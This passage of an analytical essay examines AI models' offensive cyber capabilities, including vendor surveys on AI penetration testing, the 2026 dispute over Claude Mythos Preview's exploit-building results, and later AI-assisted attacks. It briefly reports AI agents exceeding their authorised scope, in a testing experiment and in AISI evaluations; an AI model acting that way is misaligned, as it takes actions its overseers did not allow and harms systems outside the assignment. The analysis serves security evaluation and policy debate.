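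The 97% figure depends on the runs being independent, which they may not be. Suppose the model can always break into 30% of networks and never into the others. Ten runs against one company picked at random would have only a 30% chance of success. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into could make one run against each of ten companies, and would again have a 97% chance of getting into at least one.

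Detection also changes the result. Let *s* be the chance that a run succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed run leads the defenders to lock the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in within *n* runs is then

*s*(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

| Chance that a failed run ends the attack (*d*) | Chance of getting in within ten runs, if *s* is 30% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
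| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

A company that catches half of the failed attempts therefore cuts the attacker's chance by about half, without making any single attempt harder. Cyber ranges where nobody responds to attacks, such as Zero Energy, give an estimate of *s* but not *d*. A company has to measure *d* on its own network, for example by hiring people to attack it and seeing how soon its security team notices.

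The two decisions also concern different models. Deployment concerns the model a team can buy today, with its safeguards on, while defence concerns the best model attackers could get while the defence plan is in force. It would be consistent for a manager to refuse to let an agent work unsupervised and to spend more on defending against one.

### What three vendors asked

Three companies that sell security products published surveys in 2026 about how organisations make deployment decisions. Cobalt sells penetration tests and is known mainly for human-led ones. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Cobalt surveyed around 450 security professionals in 2025 and again in 2026. Flashpoint sells threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate*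 (Gibson, 2026) gives Flashpoint's October results. Intruder sells AI agents that carry out penetration tests. *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes Intruder's survey of 500 security and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain.

| Company | What the question was about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Preferred way of testing for weaknesses | Full automation 9% (29% in 2025); people and automation together 47%; automation for low-risk systems 44% |
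| Flashpoint | Whether threat intelligence teams use AI agents | In regular use 25%; in a pilot 20%; perhaps within 12 to 24 months 35%; no plans 20% |
| Intruder | Use of AI penetration testing | Across the organisation 55%; tried but not widely adopted 36%; no plans to try it under 1% |
| Intruder | Biggest barriers to adoption | Data privacy 40%; safety on live systems 36%; acceptance by auditors and regulators 28%; quality of the testing about 25% |

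Cobalt's 9% is easy to misread. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) describes it as the share who prefer full automation. Muncaster presents it as the share of organisations that rely entirely on AI for testing, and *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presents it in its headline as a measure of trust. A person can trust a tool and use it every day without wanting it to do the whole job. Bright Defense's *Confidence in Automated Pen Testing Drops to 9%* (2026) notes that the figure does not mean automated testing works only 9% of the time, or that the other 91% reject AI tools. For low-risk systems, Bright Defense gives the 44% figure, while Muncaster gives 47%.

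Cobalt also found that 78% of security teams had experienced false negatives, meaning flaws that automated tools missed. A team could presumably answer yes after one missed flaw, so the figure doesn't measure how often the tools miss flaws. It also doesn't show that people miss fewer flaws. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the testers without a model missed 58 findings that the assisted testers made.

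The 78% may not be about language models. The question was about "automated scanning tools", many of which only look for known patterns. Cobalt's security chief, whom Muncaster quotes, contrasted "the automated scanners we have today" with tools like Mythos, and predicted that the newer tools would miss even more without human guidance. Cobalt sells such guidance, and the survey does not test the prediction.

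Only about a quarter of Intruder's respondents named quality as one of the biggest barriers to adoption. This can be consistent with Cobalt's result because the two questions are different. Someone whose scanner missed a serious flaw last year could answer yes to Cobalt and then tell Intruder that data privacy worries them more. The concerns about privacy and live systems are also mostly permission beliefs, which a higher test score would not change.

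Flashpoint's figures appeared under opposite headlines. Gibson's headline described teams as turning to AI agents, while Palmer (2026) called his article *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. In *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?*, Sandle (2026) added the 25% and the 20% together and wrote that almost half of organisations were using or piloting agents. The meaning of the 35% is also unclear, because Gibson writes that these teams plan to adopt agents and Palmer writes that they are looking into it.

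Neither Gibson nor Palmer gives the number of respondents, and it may have been very small. Every percentage they report is a multiple of five, as it would be in a survey of 20 people. Flashpoint may have rounded its figures, but if there were 20 respondents, the 25% who use agents would be five people, and the margin of error would be about 19 points either way.

Each company's results suit what it sells. Intruder, whose agents can test continuously, announced in October 2026 that nine in ten leaders considered the annual penetration test dead. Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, reported that half of its respondents expected to spend more on it. Cobalt (2026) launched Autonomous Pentest four weeks after publishing its survey. Cobalt's human testers direct every engagement and review the plan, so the product is what Cobalt called a hybrid in its survey.

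Synack's *The New Standard* shows how much survey answers depend on the question. It reports that 87% of organisations have high or complete trust in AI agents for penetration testing, while 64% prefer testing that people have validated, which is what Synack sells. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers. They may be reasoning as in the first calculation, where a model that is right 95% of the time deserves a lot of trust but its output is still worth a $500 check.

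### Contracts and regulators

Some organisations have little choice about how much to automate. CREST, a body that accredits security testing companies, surveyed 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the methods of a particular kind of attacker, often against a bank. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% used AI beyond the experimental stage, most commonly for reports and assessment, but none of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI run tests on its own.

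Client consent and rules about who may test both constrain deployment. In the same survey, 92% thought a provider needed a client's explicit approval before sending the client's information to an outside AI service, and 62% thought it needed such approval for autonomous testing. Bright Defense notes that the security standard for companies that handle payment cards requires a qualified tester who is independent of the team responsible for the system. A company could therefore still need its usual tester to satisfy an auditor, even if it were sure that an agent finds more flaws.

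Human approval can also distort the result of a simulated attack. If an agent has to wait an hour for permission before each risky step, the bank's security team gets an extra hour to notice it, which it wouldn't get with a criminal's agent. CREST recommends that testers record such delays and consider how they affect the conclusions. Otherwise a sensible precaution could lead the bank to underestimate real attackers.

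### Why support for full automation fell

If the two samples were comparable, the fall from 29% to 9% in Cobalt's survey is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about five points. The fall could have happened because the tools became worse, people learned more about them, or the question changed.

The decline in trust probably isn't due to worse tools, since Forescout's repeated test and AISI's puzzles both showed large improvements over roughly the same period. But the work may have become harder, in which case even improved tools could do worse. Muncaster says that a big reason for the decline is the complexity of AI applications, which companies increasingly need to test. Cobalt rated 32% of the flaws it found in such applications as high risk, compared with 12% elsewhere. Even if the tools' accuracy stayed the same, more companies might find it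 too low as they moved from trying the tools on unimportant systems to considering them for important ones, where errors do more damage.

Experience is a better-supported explanation. OODA Loop's *AI decline confidence in autonomous penetration testing falls* summarises a report by the news site Dark Reading that optimism faded after a year of testing. Security chiefs had found that the tools had blind spots, raised false alarms and could use up their AI budgets. This is consistent with people relying on demonstrations and test scores in 2025 and then discovering the transfer gap for themselves. To confirm this, Cobalt would have to show that support fell most among people who had used the tools.

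The question may also have changed. The three answers for 2026 add up to exactly 100%. Muncaster reports that the hybrid and low-risk answers each rose by 22 points. If that and Bright Defense's 44% are both right, the 2025 answers were 29%, 25% and 22%, which add up to 76%. About a quarter of the 2025 respondents must then have given some other answer, or none, and nobody did in 2026. The survey may have dropped an option. That alone would not explain the fall in the full-automation answer, because removing an option tends to raise the shares of those that remain. But new wording could have drawn people away from full automation, for instance by making the low-risk option more attractive.

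Trust in AI did not fall everywhere. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) surveyed 500 security professionals, and 97% described positive outcomes from AI in security operations. Rapid7 sells security software and paid for the survey, and "positive outcomes" is an easy standard to meet. Still, this result and Synack's 87% suggest that Cobalt's respondents turned against relying completely on automation rather than against AI. The shift probably came mainly from experience and partly from harder targets, but a change in survey wording could also explain it.

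### The cost of expecting too little

A team that underrates models may leave useful tools unused. How much this matters depends on what the team would do instead, which is often nothing. In Intruder's survey, 68% of organisations released new code at least daily, but 47% went more than a month between full penetration tests of even their most frequently tested application. Between tests, 42% accepted the risk and released code without further security checks. If nobody would otherwise test the code, a tool that finds only half of the flaws is still an improvement. It is fair to compare the tool with a skilled tester only if the company would otherwise have hired one.

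Companies that underrate attackers fix known flaws too slowly. CERT-EU, which protects the computer systems of the European Union's institutions, warns in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that AI tools find and exploit flaws too fast for the traditional patching cycle. It cites a Google estimate that the mean time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw has fallen to minus seven days, and concludes that attackers typically exploit flaws before a patch exists.

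A mean does not show what is typical, however. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after a patch is released and a tenth flaw 97 days before, the mean is minus seven days, even though patching within two days would have prevented nine of the ten attacks. The Hacker News cites another estimate, of one day. A company needs ways to limit and detect break-ins if attackers strike before a patch exists, but it needs to patch within hours if they strike a day after the patch is released. Neither figure shows how much of the change is due to AI.

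Patching in a hurry is risky because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect, so careful companies test each one before installing it. Runtime's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026) reports that patching has become harder to manage every month, and that security professionals expected a flood of patches in the second half of the year, after AI companies introduced powerful models for security work. When more patches arrive, companies have to test faster, test less or wait longer.

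Whether a company should install a patch immediately or test it first depends on the flaw it fixes. Suppose that an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that would cost $200,000, and that a week of testing would prevent the outage. Installing the patch immediately costs $4,000 on average. If waiting a week adds a 0.5% chance of a break-in that would cost $500,000, waiting costs $2,500 on average, and the company should test first. If the added chance is 2%, waiting costs $10,000 on average, and the company should install the patch immediately. A company can therefore lose money by either overestimating or underestimating the urgency of a flaw.

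### The cost of expecting too much

When a team overrates how reliably a model finds security flaws, the greatest danger is that the model will report no problems in a system that has serious ones. Bright Defense, which sells penetration tests done by people, calls this false assurance. A false alarm wastes a few hours, but a missed flaw can lead managers to approve a release, reassure customers and move the budget elsewhere. Bright Defense says automated tools are weakest at finding flaws in business logic, such as a shop website that lets customers apply the same refund twice. Each request to the site can look normal, so someone has to know how refunds are supposed to work to spot the flaw. This advice is partly based on guidance about older scanners, and agents may do better.

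Agents that act can also do damage directly, as when the assisted testers in Yu and colleagues' experiment went out of scope hundreds of times. Some of Flashpoint's respondents already let agents block internet addresses. Palmer quotes one respondent as saying, "An agent that’s confidently wrong is worse than one that’s slow." Whether that is true depends on the action. Somebody can unblock a wrongly blocked address in a minute, but a wrongly deleted database may be gone for good. The two actions therefore have different values of *L* in the first calculation, so the same agent can have permission for one and not the other.

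A team that checks all of a model's output can still expect too much if it assumes that checking will always be quick. SANS, which trains security professionals, advises testers to treat AI output as a lead to investigate, not as a conclusion to pass on. Investigating leads takes time, and models produce them quickly. Pentest-Tools.com, which sells testing software, surveyed 158 practitioners who use AI tools and found that only 20.3% had a process for sorting large numbers of AI findings (*AI pentesting in 2026*, 2026). ProjectDiscovery's *The trust gap behind the AI coding boom* describes a "validation tax" that takes up most of a security team's week, though the company sells a product that it says will reduce that time.

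A backlog changes the calculation. If each check takes an hour and a team has 40 hours a week, it can check 40 findings a week. When an agent produces 100 in that time, the team has to leave 60 unchecked, even if the formula shows that all 100 are worth checking. Checking a doubtful finding then makes a more important one wait. A second agent may add little unless the team is good at choosing which findings to check first.

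### Tests of one's own

A team can rely less on vendors' surveys and other people's benchmarks by keeping a fixed set of tasks from its own work and running every new model on them. Finished jobs are a good source because the team already knows what there was to find. The set should include tasks that current models fail, because beliefs about what models can't do are the most likely to go out of date, and a few easy tasks to show whether an update has made something worse. In security tests, some systems should have no serious flaw, so that a model that always reports one loses points. Others should include a machine that the model can reach but isn't allowed to access. The team also needs its clients' permission to use material from their jobs, or copies with the identifying details removed, and should keep the tasks private so that the answers don't end up in training data.

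The model is only part of what the team is testing. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, lists the harness (or scaffold), the logs, the guardrails and human review among the things that make a model's output reliable. Each record should therefore give the model, its version, the scaffold, the budget and the date. If the team changes the model and the scaffold at once, as Forescout did, it will not know which of them changed the results.

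A small set of tasks can reveal a large change. Suppose a team runs an old and a new model on the same 20 tasks, and the new one solves six that the old one failed and fails none that the old one solved. If both models were equally good, each of the six differences would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of all six favouring the same model would be 2 × 0.5^6, or about 3%. With three gains and no losses, the chance would be 25%, so the team should run more tasks before drawing a conclusion.

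But twenty tasks are far too few to justify removing a check. To be 95% confident that a model is right more than 99% of the time, a team needs about 299 consecutive outputs without an error, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. A perfect score on 20 tasks could come from a model that is wrong one time in eight. To check for missed flaws, Bright Defense recommends regularly comparing automated results with a human test of the same system. This comparison also gives the team an estimate of *q*.

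With little extra work, the team can measure its own beliefs by having everyone write down, before each run, how many of the tasks they expect the model to solve. The difference between these forecasts and the result is the belief gap, which none of the vendors' surveys can provide. If the team also records how the model does on live jobs, it can estimate the transfer gap.

The most useful records may be of failures, written in enough detail for someone to repeat the test. An example is "In April this model, with these tools and a two-hour limit, found the exposed password but did not try it on the second server." A colleague can rerun that test in an afternoon when the next model comes out, but would have no reason to look again after reading only that "models can't chain weaknesses."

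## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it warned that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave only about 50 organisations access. Most security teams could not test the model themselves, so they had to judge the warning from what Anthropic published and a few outside tests. Many security professionals thought the warning was exaggerated.

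### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic made the main claims in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported using the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model found nearly all of them without human guidance and built many working exploits. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would misuse them, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

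In support, Anthropic described three examples of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing it. In the Linux kernel, the model had combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

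For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the details. When the company releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash and so existed in April. Until then, the hash gives no evidence that the flaw is real or serious.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their own software first. It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days.

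Some press coverage was much more dramatic. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes a *New York Times* column by Thomas Friedman, who wrote that if the model became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group could hack any major infrastructure system.

### Small models and the same bugs

The most widely repeated objection came from Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, a startup whose AI system had been finding flaws in open-source software since mid-2025. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described giving some of Anthropic's showcased bugs to eight small or cheap models, most of which anyone can download. One bug was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an attacker take over a machine remotely. A function copied up to 400 bytes of an incoming message into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking the length. All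 eight models noticed the problem.

But Fort had already done most of the searching for the models. He gave each one only the faulty function and an explanation that the length came from the network. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files, and a model that starts with all of them has to find the relevant code first. Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what these models would find by themselves, though he argued that a good scaffold can pick out suspicious code for them. The OpenBSD bug was also much harder, and only one of the eight models fully explained it, while another labeled the code secure.

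A model that labels all code faulty would also pass the FreeBSD test. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave several models the repaired function, and most still reported a vulnerability. He then built a simple scanner, described in his *System Over Model*, that gives a cheap model one whole file at a time and makes it review its own findings. For each model with three runs in the repair test, the table gives the number of correct answers.

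| Model | Faulty function | Repaired function | Whole file with the bug | Whole file after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 0 | – | – |

False alarms matter much more when a model searches a whole program than when it checks one function. Suppose that 10 files out of 10,000 contain a serious flaw, and a model detects all 10 but also flags half of the other files. It will raise about 5,000 alarms, of which only 10 are real. If it flags only 1% of the other files, it will raise about 110 alarms, and a small team can check them all.

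Fort also ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel. The scanner produced hundreds of findings, and he reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with help from coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one as a bug, and the security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. The model fees for all this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, came to less than $100.

The kernel scan is a good answer to the complaint that Fort had shown the models where to look, but it supports a narrower conclusion than many readers drew from the first test. Fort had tuned the scanner's prompts for memory errors like the one in FreeBSD, and he expected it to miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found elsewhere. The scanner also didn't try to turn its findings into attacks.

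The first test seemed to have more support than it did because people quoted it. Newport listed it twice, once as Fort's work and once as the work of the head of the AI company Hugging Face. A reader pointed out that the head of Hugging Face had only been quoting Fort.

### The browser without its sandbox

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, objected to a demonstration involving the Firefox browser. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he pointed out that Anthropic had switched off the browser's protective sandbox. He considered the demonstration a proof of concept, not an immediate threat.

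flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile review of Anthropic's technical report on the model, gives more detail. Anthropic started with 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, and Mythos Preview made five attempts with each group. It ran its own code on the target in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72.4%. Nearly all of the successes used the same two bugs, which Firefox's makers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

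The 181 is therefore the number of successful attempts, not of different attacks. But flyingpenguin goes too far in concluding that Mythos Preview was no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model. Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the same two bugs as promising but failed to exploit them, so a comparison without those bugs leaves out the cases where the models differed most. The demonstration is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits, but it doesn't show that the model could take over an up-to-date browser.

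### What outsiders could check

Security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie took a more mixed view in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They wrote that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly, but complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel", without the model's false alarms. Anthropic had reported that security contractors reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

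Critics stressed that reviewers had checked only 198 of the thousands of claimed flaws. If Anthropic had picked those 198 at random, however, the margin of error on the 89% agreement about severity would be only about four percentage points. Schneier and Lie identified the more serious problem, which is that agreement about severity doesn't show how many false alarms were in the model's unfiltered output.

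Schneier and Lie also expected the model to do best on widely used software, because its training data included so much of that software. It might do worse on medical devices or industrial equipment, but an attacker who knew those systems well could supply the missing expertise. They wanted independent audits and funded access for outside researchers, so that one company would not decide alone whose software to protect first.

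Anthropic also stood to gain from the announcement. As flyingpenguin noted, the $100 million was credit for using the product the partners were supposed to assess, and none of them had yet confirmed a specific finding. But some of the doubters had commercial interests too. AISLE offers a competing service, which would be harder to sell if customers believed only a restricted model could do the job. In November 2026 AISLE announced that Cohere, an AI developer, had bought it.

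### Practitioners and policymakers

By May, security professionals and governments were reacting quite differently, as Reuters described in an analysis that Insurance Journal published as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Officials in several countries had met with banks to assess the risk, and the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He called the model a real technical advance but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to the field.

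A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had already been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years". The harder part was confirming the bugs, ranking them and fixing them without breaking anything. But the researcher also said Mythos found more bugs with simpler instructions, which lowered the skill an attacker would need. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, said criminals were already completing ransomware attacks in under an hour, and most threats didn't involve AI.

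Policy analysts did not necessarily disagree with these facts. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, calls for urgent action on national-security grounds but also notes that models had shown sophisticated abilities throughout 2025. Part of the disagreement was about timing. A security chief with a long list of unpatched servers could reasonably work on those in May, but a government that wanted rules in place before attackers had such a model needed to start early.

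The two groups also often argued about different claims. A person can believe that Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws without believing that this ability was new, that no other model had it, or that it would soon cause serious harm. Anthropic never claimed that its lead would last, and its announcement described a year of improvement in earlier models.

### The ability was real

The claim that the model could find and exploit serious flaws has held up well. In AISI's independent test in April, the model completed The Last Ones, though nobody was defending that network. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

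Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that in April, 21 organisations together publicly disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. Epoch AI warns that Project Glasswing also increased spending on the search for vulnerabilities, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs. But flyingpenguin's *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?* points out that Mozilla had both changed the model and greatly improved its scaffold. The bugs were real, but the two changes together make it hard to say how much better Mythos Preview was than its predecessor.

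The results for curl were much less impressive. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code, but Stenberg announced only one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but also wrote that all modern models were now good at finding security flaws.

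Later discoveries make it unlikely that Mythos Preview found little in curl because the earlier tools had left little to find. In June, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reported that AISLE and others had since found 18 more vulnerabilities. One was 25 years old, so Mythos Preview had presumably read the faulty code and missed the bug. In the autumn, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced another 22, including one of high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021.

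A single scan by Mythos Preview could therefore miss a lot. That doesn't show that it is worse than the other tools, because many people using different tools had months to find what it missed.

### What was new

AI had been finding previously unknown software flaws well before April 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that an AI agent had found one in SQLite, a common database, in 2024. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley found 15 with AI, and Google found about 20. Newport notes that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with more than 500. The Linux Foundation is a Glasswing partner, yet its *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) dates the leap in models' coding ability to late autumn 2025.

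The evidence of a leap is much stronger for building exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two benchmarks led by university researchers. One of them, ExploitGym, gives a model two hours to turn a known flaw into an attack that runs the model's own code, with some of the target's defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks using the intended flaw, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15.

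On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview got its own code to run in 21 of 41 tasks, while no other model did so in any task with the standard scaffold. The benchmark partly answers Marcus's objection, because a barrier that protects memory inside the browser's JavaScript engine stays on during the tests. To take over the computer, an attacker would still have to get past the browser's outer sandbox. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but ExploitBench's creators checked those results.

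Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Meserole told Congress that the latest models were on trend. He leads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, so he was not speaking as an opponent of the company.

The two assessments are compatible because they measure different things. Meserole relied on a programming benchmark, where the forecast score was 87% and the actual score was 93%, and on AI's record of finding software flaws. Both fit a steady trend. The advance in April was mainly in turning flaws into working attacks, which many of the sceptics' comparisons did not test.

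### How long the lead lasted

Mythos Preview was not the only model that could do this kind of work. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched it on AISI's puzzles. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later counted three publicly recorded FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for Anthropic and AISLE in the same release cycle.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why GPT-5.5 looked closer to Mythos Preview than it was. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received, and several benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the models. On Epoch AI's combined index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, compared with seven for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits lasted longer than a few weeks but was gone by the end of the year, by which time GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench.

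*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had caught up, so restricting the best models could no longer keep their abilities from criminals. That was premature for building exploits, at which the open-weight model Kimi K3 was still far behind in July.

Anthropic released a Mythos model with added safeguards in June. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called the pattern "Scare, hype, release" and compared it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which the company described in 2019 as too dangerous to release. Several people who worked on that announcement later moved to Anthropic. But Anthropic had written in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had suitable safeguards. The release is evidence of a bluff only if the safeguards were too weak to make a difference.

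### The attacks of autumn 2026

Anthropic had warned that such abilities could make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive". When Reuters published its analysis in May, attacks had not obviously surged, although Google had just reported the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw. Attacks rose sharply in the autumn.

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

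Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, at least seven times the rate in the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest, and reports can arrive well after the break-ins they describe.

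On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). The warning is stronger evidence of attempts than of damage, because a campaign that targets a power company may fail to get in.

These reports support the prediction that AI would soon make attacks more frequent. They also support the practitioners who said the main danger was familiar weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix. More frequent attacks can do more harm even if the methods are not new. If 1% of attempts succeed, a gang that uses AI to go from 100 attempts a month to 1,000 gets into ten networks a month instead of one.

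The reports are poor evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, because none links the rise to that model. They also don't show the attacks on "any major infrastructure system" by "every criminal actor" that Friedman feared. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos would become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or from late November at the earliest. Most of the autumn attacks therefore came before Anthropic expected the ability to be widespread.

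## What makes a warning about AI capability credible

Few people who hear a warning about an AI model have read the test report behind it. They usually see a headline or a colleague's message about an announcement based on the report. Details are lost at each stage, so people have to judge the warning partly by who is giving it.

### From a test to a headline

When AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, it explained in the second paragraph that it had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". In a short post on X that Constantin quotes, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests and that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". He did not mention the disabled safeguards or the lack of a security team in the post.

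Constantin's headline used "blew through" and "in five hours", but five hours was the time of the fastest run, not a typical one. Shanklin's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), gives the same time. Kovacs's headline, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026), also leaves out the conditions.

*Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, begins by contrasting five months of work on the network with five hours of testing. Building a network and breaking into it are different tasks, so a more useful comparison would be with the time skilled people would need to break into the same network, like the 20 hours AISI estimated for The Last Ones.

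Even short coverage can include the conditions behind a result. Thesis9 mentioned the disabled safeguards, the absence of defenders and the models' accidental head start in its opening paragraph. Constantin mentioned the disabled safeguards under the headline but left the head start for a later section. Readers who get that far may still keep a wrong first impression. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues found in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014) that a misleading headline can distort what people remember and infer even after they read an accurate article.

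Exaggeration in the news sometimes starts with the organisation being reported on. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research behind them and the news stories that followed. When a press release overstated a finding about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the difference, but it suggests that organisations have a lot of influence over how the press reports their results. The most dramatic words in Constantin's headline came from AISI's own chief executive.

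A professional who sees only the headline has to guess the test conditions. A penetration tester might wrongly assume that the model got past a working security team, find that implausible and dismiss the whole result. A manager might make the same mistake and believe the result.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

A warning is good evidence if its source would be much more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. In terms of odds,

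odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the claim is true) / (chance of the warning if it is false)

The same warning can deserve different responses depending on who gives it. As an invented example, suppose a security manager thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true. A company that sells protection against the danger would give the warning 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so its warning should raise the manager's estimate only to 27%. A testing institute would give the same warning 80% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false, so its warning should raise the estimate to 80%.

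A source's interest matters because it raises the chance of a false warning, and people take this into account. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966), students read the opinions of a convicted criminal. He was much more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, against his own interest, than when he argued for giving them less.

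A source's record helps people estimate how often its warnings are false. Slovic (1993) reported in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* that when people imagined news about a nuclear power plant, bad news lowered their trust much more than good news raised it. The participants only predicted their reactions, which may differ from real ones. But if the pattern holds, one exposed exaggeration could lower trust in a source more than several accurate warnings raise it.

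A source has more to lose by getting a claim wrong if outsiders can check it, and they may find that only part of it is right. In the summer of 2026, AISI reported that models had gone "beyond their authorized scope" in one of its tests, and it published some of the prompts. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Bruce Schneier read them and agreed that the models had gone beyond the assignment, but added that they "didn’t actually break any explicit prohibitions". OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents without publishing their prompts, so outsiders could not tell whether those models had broken explicit prohibitions or only gone beyond the assignment.

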